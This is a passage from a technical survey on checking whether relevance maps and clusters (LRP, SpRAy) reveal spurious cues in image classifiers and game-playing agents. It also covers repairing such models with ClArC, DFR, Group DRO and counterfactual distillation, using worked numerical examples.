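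The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it lowers the score for the correct class. A method can find that object without distinguishing between classes. Distinguishing between outputs matters more for an agent, because a game screen has many important objects and the map is meant to explain why the agent chose one action over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from such modified rules show what input information the network used, not a score for each input. If so, a region's brightness in the map does not measure how much it affected the network's output.

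### Removing the highlighted pixels

A deletion test covers regions in order of relevance, and a faster fall in the Q-value counts as a better ranking. In the network from the earlier worked example, x₁ measures the sticker, x₂ measures the label, and the Q-value for turning left is 4. Deleting x₁ first lowers the Q-value to 2 and then to 0, while deleting x₂ first lowers it to 3 and then to 0. The basic rule, which ranks x₁ first, therefore scores better on this test than the selective rule, which ranks x₂ first.

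The result of a deletion test depends on the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and which class's score the tester measures, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans. Filling patches with a fixed value can confound the comparison, because the network may be reacting to the filler. Retraining the network on the altered pictures avoids this problem. In a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that used retraining, several methods ranked pixels hardly better than chance. But a retrained agent may learn a different cue, so retraining provides little evidence about the agent intended for deployment.

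In a game, a deletion test that fills deleted areas with black cannot delete a gap in a wall of bricks, because the gap is already black. A deletion test on one Q-value can also give a map a high score for marking input that does not change the agent's action. In the worked network, deleting the label lowers the Q-value of turning left, but the robot still turns left because the Q-value of turning right falls further. A test for agents should therefore record whether the chosen action changes. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) extends the evaluation of maps to agents, but it covers perturbation maps, not LRP.

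### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

The experiments with hint pixels and deletion start with a cue or a map to check. SpRAy's developers make the more ambitious claim that it can reveal cues nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the detection of such cues in image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested four kinds of gradient-based map and two other types of explanation, but not LRP or clusters of maps.

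The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with one of three cues planted in a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they used a counterfactual test rather than the explanations they were studying. They added the cue to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class and measured how often it switched to that class. They counted a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

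The maps could reveal a cue that was easy to see if the tester already knew what it was. They were less effective when the cue was a blurred background, and they also marked the cue in networks that did not rely on it. To test for an unknown cue, the researchers compared maps from faulty and sound networks on pictures without the cue, and the maps did not reliably distinguish the two.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants recognise the faulty networks if they did not already know about the possible cues. Only one type helped the participants who did know, and only for visible cues. That type measured how much the network relied on a concept that the user had to name in advance.

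*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. But if the evidence is a measurable difference between the maps of faulty and sound networks, it is of limited help to a tester who has no sound network for comparison.

When the cue is unknown, SpRAy has an advantage over the tests because it searches a large collection in which the cue may be present. It led its developers to the borders of the aeroplane pictures, which they had missed by eye. However, that was one cue in one classifier, and the clusters from the two Atari games revealed no new cue. Neither result measures how often SpRAy finds a cue that is present or how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms are a particular concern because maps that mark an unused feature can still form a neat cluster.

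Adebayo and colleagues' design would work for agents too. Researchers could train twenty agents, ten of them with a planted cue, and then test them on edited states to confirm which ones depend on it. People who don't know the cue would then inspect the clusters from each agent and say what, if anything, is wrong.

### Changing features in critical states

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) does not use relevance maps. Its method applies to agents whose input is a list of named features, and looks for features that mislead the agent when their usual relationships no longer hold.

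The first step is to choose *critical states*, where the agent's estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state it can reach with its next action. In these states, the agent is often about to complete part of its task. The method also trains a second network to act on different subsets of the features, with a separate policy for each subset. De Haan and colleagues did much the same for imitation learning.

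Next, the program changes the value of one feature in each critical state. It keeps the altered state only if its novelty is above 0.9. Novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent visited that state in recorded play, or 1 if the agent never visited it. A state with two visits scores 0.71, so the program keeps only states visited at most once.

The original agent and the subset policies then play on from the altered state for a few steps. If the agent fails where a subset policy does well, the program flags the state. A common problem in such tests is that a change can make the task impossible. In that case, all the policies should fail, so the program does not flag the state.

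Gajcin and Dusparic tried the method on two small tasks, each with an agent they had deliberately made to rely on the wrong feature. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. The agent relied on a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. In the second, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. It copied the other car and ignored the light. After each test, they trained a new agent that used better features in the problematic situations.

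| Agent | Critical states | Altered versions per state | States flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, follows the description | 16 | 8.81 | 4 |
| Taxi, retrained | 16 | 8.43 | 0 |
| Traffic, follows the car | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Traffic, retrained | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The program flagged four taxi states, one for each destination, in which the passenger was aboard and ready to get out. It flagged no pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. In the traffic task, it flagged the state in which the light was red and the car ahead kept driving. That car's movement is misleading at a red light, but elsewhere the agent needs it to avoid a collision. A single average over all states would hide this difference.

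These results show that the method works when there are few features and the fault is known. The taxi agent's five features allow 32 subsets and the traffic agent's six allow 64, but the researchers trained policies for only four subsets in the taxi task and three in the traffic task, chosen with the tasks and the planted faults in mind. A person also had to work out which part of the task each flagged state represented. An agent whose input is pixels has no list of features to alter, so a tester would first need something like the object extractor that Delfosse and colleagues used in Pong. Because the method starts from critical states, it can also miss a cue that matters halfway through a task.

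### Newer evaluations

Recent work has made maps of agents more systematic, but not necessarily more accurate. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the relevance measurements in Breakout, using LRP as its main method to measure how an agent's attention develops over training. It also describes a 2021 study in which the perturbation maps of Atari agents came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved. This resemblance does not show that the maps are accurate, because people and agents can play equally well using different information.

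Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that explanations of agents still lack a known truth to check them against. They note that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the case where they had inserted the cue themselves. Maier, Bayer and Krauss therefore rebuild the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. It reproduces the memory and screen of the original emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Because every step of the console's computation is known, a researcher can determine which part of memory produced a pixel and compare a method's answer with it.

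So far, they have demonstrated this only with gradients, on the path from the joystick to the screen. A method that explains the console correctly could still fail on a neural network, and knowing how the console draws a ball does not show how an agent decides where to move. But the console could expose methods that give wrong answers even when the right one is available.

### Proposing a cue and confirming it

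The evidence supports using maps and clusters to propose cues, and experiments to confirm them. Maps drew attention to the score in Amidar and to the hint pixels, and clusters to the borders of the aeroplane pictures. In each case, the evidence that the cue mattered came from changing it or from having planted it. Yang and colleagues used a meaningless label to induce searches in a language model, which shows that a tester who already has a candidate cue doesn't need a map.

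*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of explanation methods, describes a failure called causal misreading, in which people want a causal answer from a method that does not provide one. That limitation is acceptable when testers use a relevance map to propose cues for experiments. A false alarm then wastes one experiment, provided they run it before anyone reports the cue as a finding or changes the agent because of it.

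To keep forming a hypothesis separate from testing it, a tester can write down the suspected cue, the action it should affect and the states in which it should matter before running the counterfactual test. For LRP, it also helps to compare the maps of different actions in the same frame first. If an LRP rule produces the same map for every action, the maps cannot be used to suggest why the agent preferred one action over the others.

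Regions with low relevance also need testing, because an agent can still depend on cues in them. A tester could choose some features without looking at the maps, such as the score, the timer and the position of fixed scenery, and check whether altering them changes the agent's choices. Features that change its choices despite receiving little relevance indicate how much the maps miss.

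## From a suspicious cluster to a repaired model

Once a counterfactual test has confirmed that a model relies on a cue, one way to repair the model is to delete every training picture that contains the cue and train again. Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards the pictures' useful content, which matters most when data are scarce, and that retraining a large network can take a great deal of computation. They developed *Class Artifact Compensation* (ClArC) to repair the trained network instead, and tested it only on image classifiers.

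### Adding the cue everywhere or projecting it out

ClArC needs a set of pictures with the cue, taken from a SpRAy cluster, and a set without it, taken from other pictures of the same class. The researchers then build a model of the cue. If it is a watermark that always appears in the same place, they cut it out of one picture to paste into others. A mannequin's head has no fixed set of pixels, so they represent it as a direction in one of the network's layers. They train a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two sets apart, and its weights give the direction, called a *concept activation vector*.

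The first variant, augmentative ClArC, adds the cue to pictures of every class and continues training. Once the watermark is as common on buses as on cartons, it no longer helps predict the class, so the network has to use other features. If the cue is a direction in a layer, training changes only the layers above it, because changing the layers below would make the direction no longer represent the cue.

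Projective ClArC requires no further training of the network. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that gives every picture the same position along the cue's direction:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here x is the list of activations, v is the cue's direction scaled to length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is the average activations for pictures without the cue. The first term removes the part of x that lies along v, and the second replaces it with the corresponding part of z.

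In an invented example, a classifier's chosen layer has two neurons, a₁ and a₂, and the classifier outputs "carton" when 2a₁ + a₂ is above 12. A watermark shifts the activations along v = (0.6, 0.8). Cartons without a watermark have mean activations z = (7, 1), whose component along v is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. A crate with the watermark has activations (6, 8), whose component along v is 10. To reduce that component to 5, the projection subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

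| Picture | Activations | Score | After projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate without watermark | (3, 4) | 10 | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Crate with watermark | (6, 8) | 20 | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Average carton without watermark | (7, 1) | 15 | (7, 1) | 15 |
| Another carton without watermark | (5, 5) | 15 | (3.8, 3.4) | 11 |

The classifier no longer classifies the watermarked crate as a carton, but it now misses the last carton. That carton has a component of 7 along v for some legitimate reason, such as the print on its side. The method assumes that only the cue varies along v. When this is false, the projection also removes useful evidence.

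### Gains and costs on photographs

To test augmentative ClArC on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 100 classes for ten epochs with a cue added to the training pictures, and gave a comparison network the same training without the cue. They then pasted each cue into every validation picture. The comparison network's accuracy fell sharply when the cue was the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, while the repaired network's accuracy recovered to about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with a watermark in Chinese characters that appeared on pictures of cartons. It did not visibly lower accuracy on ordinary pictures in any of these tests.

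The repair for the watermark on garbage trucks made hardly any difference, because pasting the watermark into other pictures barely affected either network. SpRAy had identified the watermark as a prominent cluster with high relevance, so even a cluster like this can lead to a repair that is hardly necessary.

The researchers tried the projection on a classifier of skin lesions. In its training data, coloured plasters appeared only next to moles of one benign class, so a classifier that relied on them might miss a cancer. The researchers imitated a plaster by adding its direction to the activations of an intermediate layer. This lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96.

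The projection removes anything added along v, whatever v represents. This apparently almost perfect repair therefore shows that the classifier kept the information it needed, but not that v represents plasters. For evidence of that, Anders and colleagues relied on relevance maps of example pictures, in which a direction from a later layer matched the plasters more precisely. Pasting real plasters next to other lesions would be a stronger test.

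The drawbacks were easier to see in a classifier of men's and women's faces, where the cue was a shirt collar. At the layer where the direction fitted best, the projection corrected 3.1% of the mistakes on women but made 0.9% of the correct answers wrong. The classifier was 94% accurate overall. If it was equally accurate on women, the projection would correct about two mistakes and add about eight in 1,000 pictures of them. It did better on men, correcting 8.4% of mistakes and making 0.4% of correct answers wrong, but overall accuracy fell. Accuracy can fall even when the repair works, because collars are a useful cue on a test set where mostly men wear them. But the direction came only from pictures of men, and on pictures of women it sometimes responded to long hair.

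Some cues cannot be isolated using the available pictures. Among the pictures of stoles, all those with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction meant to capture the corners also captured the stole.

### Finding more examples of the cue

A better set of examples gives a better direction, and Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe a semi-automated way to collect one in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They start with a few pictures that contain the cue, found through clusters of relevance maps or through unusual features inside the network, and compute a first direction v. They then score every other picture by its component along v, vᵀx. A person inspects the highest-scoring pictures and corrects their labels, and the program computes the direction again. In the carton example, the watermarked crate scores 10 and the clean pictures score between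 5 and 7, so the person would inspect the crate first.

LRP can also show where the cue is. Pahde and colleagues apply LRP to the score vᵀx instead of the network's output, which produces a relevance map of the cue. Thresholding this map gives a mask that other repair methods can use. Masks do not suit every cue, since a scanner may tint the whole picture and a ruler may cover part of the lesion.

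The researchers applied the framework to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, using both older image networks and vision transformers. They report finding both planted and naturally occurring cues and reducing their effects. So there is a complete method for medical classifiers that finds a cue, models it, repairs the network and tests it again, with a person checking the labels.

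### Repair with little data and a strong correlation

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy and five repair methods under harder conditions. Each data set had 1,000 pictures and two classes, except for one small medical collection, which they used unchanged. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of pictures, leaving only eight exceptions per class for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric versions, the cue appeared in half the pictures of one class and almost none of the other.

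All the networks were ResNet-18s. On Squares, a set of artificial pictures, they had to classify the brightness of a small square, and the cue was the brightness of the background. One network scored 97.5% on the validation pictures and 51.1% on a test set where the cue carried no information, which is close to guessing.

Four of the repairs need to know both the class and the cue for at least some of the pictures:

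- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each combination of class and cue.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to the combinations on which the network does worst.
- Projective ClArC works as above, here with some fine-tuning afterwards.
- Right-reason ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how strongly its output responds to a small step along v.

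The researchers ran these four methods twice, first with the true labels for the cue and then with labels from SpRAy. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), does not use cue labels. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. Where there are two figures, the first is for true labels and the second for SpRAy labels.

| Data set and cue | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right-reason ClArC | CFKD |
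|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric: same cue | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric: opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tumour tissue, asymmetric: colour tint of the hospital | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
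| Ovarian follicles: size | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

SpRAy gave usable labels for these five of the nine data sets. The labels were almost perfect on Squares. On the smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 pictures in one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. It gave no usable labels when the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender.

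Even the usable labels took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering almost never gave good enough results, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without that knowledge would have reached the same clusters.

SpRAy may have found a different cue in some of the failures. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and the blond-hair pictures by background colour. The networks may have relied on these cues, but nobody tested this.

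The shortage of exceptions also made it hard to choose among repaired networks. With two validation pictures in a group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a method with many settings will produce some networks that get both pictures right by luck. For one of the blond-hair sets, projective ClArC worked best at the sixth layer, but validation accuracy was highest at the first. With SpRAy labels on the follicles, right-reason ClArC did worse than the unrepaired network, and choosing by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random.

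DFR had a different problem. The networks had usually memorised the few exceptions during the original training, so they already classified the fine-tuning pictures correctly. The error was therefore close to zero, and the last layer barely changed. Held-out pictures would probably have helped, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data.

### Generating counterexamples

CFKD creates the exceptions that the training data lacks, which are pictures where the cue doesn't match the class. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed too. If a face still isn't smiling and only the watermark has become bolder, the altered picture keeps the label "not smiling" and is added to the training set. Bender and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and returned to it in a 2025 paper on generating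 counterexamples. In the 2023 work, it reduced a network's reliance on a cue even when the cue matched the class in every original training picture, whereas the other four methods need at least some exceptions.

In the comparison, CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine data sets and the second highest on two. On the asymmetric blond-hair set, it raised accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method exceeded 78.6%. On the asymmetric tissue images, it did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the reason, partly because judging an altered tissue image takes expert knowledge.

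Two features of the comparison favour CFKD. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, so it provided information that the other methods lacked. It also helped determine when to stop training, so CFKD did not depend on the unreliable validation scores. Delzer and Bender co-wrote the 2025 paper on the method, so a test by an unconnected group would carry more weight. Still, the results suggest that a reliable source of counterexamples helps more than a clever way of reusing a few exceptions.

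### What changes for an agent

ClArC computes a cue's direction by comparing pictures with and without the cue within one class, so that the two sets differ in little else. An agent's states have no class labels, and sorting them by the agent's chosen action is a poor substitute because the cue may have determined that action. DFR and Group DRO would need each state labelled with its best action, which is usually what the agent was supposed to learn.

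In a game, unlike in a collection of photographs, a tester can get around this by saving a state, editing the cue in and out, and recording the network's activations for both versions. The rest of each state is held fixed, so the average difference in activations over many states is a candidate for v. The tester should still check it on states that were not used in the average.

Removing the direction may not change what the agent does. In a DQN, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant. If w_left and w_right are the weights for two actions, the projection reduces the lead of left over right by

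(w_left − w_right)·v × (v·x − v·z)

If the first factor is 0.2 and the state lies 4 units beyond the average along v, the lead shrinks by 0.8. If the cue raises both Q-values equally, the first factor is zero and the choice stays the same. For example, a direction for the tunnel in Breakout might mainly encode that the agent is about to score many points. Projecting it out would distort the agent's Q-value estimates without revealing much about its choices.

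A repaired agent also visits different states. The tester fits v to states that the old policy visited, but the new policy may soon reach states where the same direction represents something else or where another cue becomes reliable, so the tester has to collect new games after the repair and repeat the search. Small side effects add up over an episode. If a projection spoiled 0.9% of an agent's choices, as it did with the correct answers on women's faces, and the errors were independent, the agent would make at least one such error in 84% of episodes with 200 decisions. Some would be harmless, but a single error can decide the outcome of an episode.

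Augmentative ClArC adds the cue to pictures. Doing the same with a DQN's replay memory requires adding the cue to both the state and the next state in each record, because editing only the first would train the network as if the cue vanished after every action.

In many tasks, the cue is sometimes useful. For example, the car ahead misled Gajcin and Dusparic's driving agent only at red lights. Projective ClArC removes a direction from every input, even where the cue is useful. Right-reason ClArC can restrict its penalty to chosen classes, and a 2024 variant, reactive ClArC, suppresses the cue only under certain conditions. To suppress the cue selectively in an agent, someone would have to specify the states where it is misleading, which may be as hard as specifying the right behaviour.

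Success is also measured differently for an agent, by its return (the total reward in an episode) in both the original game and a version where the cue is broken. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers 95 of 100 parcels when the stickers are in their usual places and 40 when they are not. A repair that changes these figures to 93 and 91 has worked. A repair that changes them to 60 and 60 has closed the gap, but it has made the robot much worse when the stickers are in their usual places. A second robot should get the same amount of extra training without the repair, as in the ImageNet tests, because extra training alone may improve both figures.

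The version of the game used for the final test should break the cue in a different way from the version used for the repair. An agent that trained against an invisible opponent in Pong may have learned to cope with an empty space on the screen, so LazyEnemy, which freezes the opponent, would be a better final test. The counterfactual test on saved states is still necessary, because a rise in return does not show which input the agent now uses.

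### Choosing a repair

There are four main places to intervene.

| Repair | What it requires | How it can fail | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the environment so that the cue and the task come apart | A simulator that can move the cue, and further training | The altered levels are too rare or break only one form of the cue | CoinRun levels with the coin in random places |
| Withhold the input | A cue that is separate from the task features | The agent loses legitimate uses of the input or finds the same information elsewhere | Pong agents trained without the opponent's position |
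| Change the reward | A way to recognise the unwanted behaviour | The agent avoids the behaviour even where it is right | A penalty for needless tool calls |
| Edit the activations | A direction that represents the cue and little else | The edit removes useful information, or the direction changes meaning in new states | None in these studies, which edited classifiers |

The agents in the first three rows all trained under the new conditions from the start. These examples show how to prevent a dependence, which is easier than removing one from a finished agent. De Haan and colleagues came closer to a repair after training. They trained a network by imitation, then used reward to choose which inputs it should act on.

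Changing the environment is usually the best choice when a simulator can make the cue unreliable. The agent can keep using the input where it helps, and the reward corrects its mistakes. Withholding the input is simpler when it has no legitimate use, as with a scoreboard. Changing the reward treats a spurious cue indirectly, because it does not specify which input the agent should stop using. Editing activations makes most sense when further training is too expensive or nobody can reproduce the cue in a simulator. It could also serve as an experiment before a longer repair, since a projection is quick to compute and easy to undo.

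It is uncertain whether anyone has used SpRAy to detect a Clever Hans effect in an agent, then repaired and retested that agent. Delfosse and colleagues completed a similar cycle in Pong, but they found the cue by reading a decision tree and then trained new agents.

The Breakout agent that sometimes fails to serve would be a manageable first case. Researchers could cluster relevance maps from many games, using only moments when no ball is in play, and see whether the paddle stands out. If a counterfactual test then confirmed that the paddle's position matters, they could continue training with the paddle placed at random after each lost ball. They would then do a final test with the agent's random actions switched off, since these hide the fault, and with the paddle starting each serve at the edge of the screen. The repair would be successful if the agent served after a larger share of lost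 balls without scoring lower in the ordinary game.
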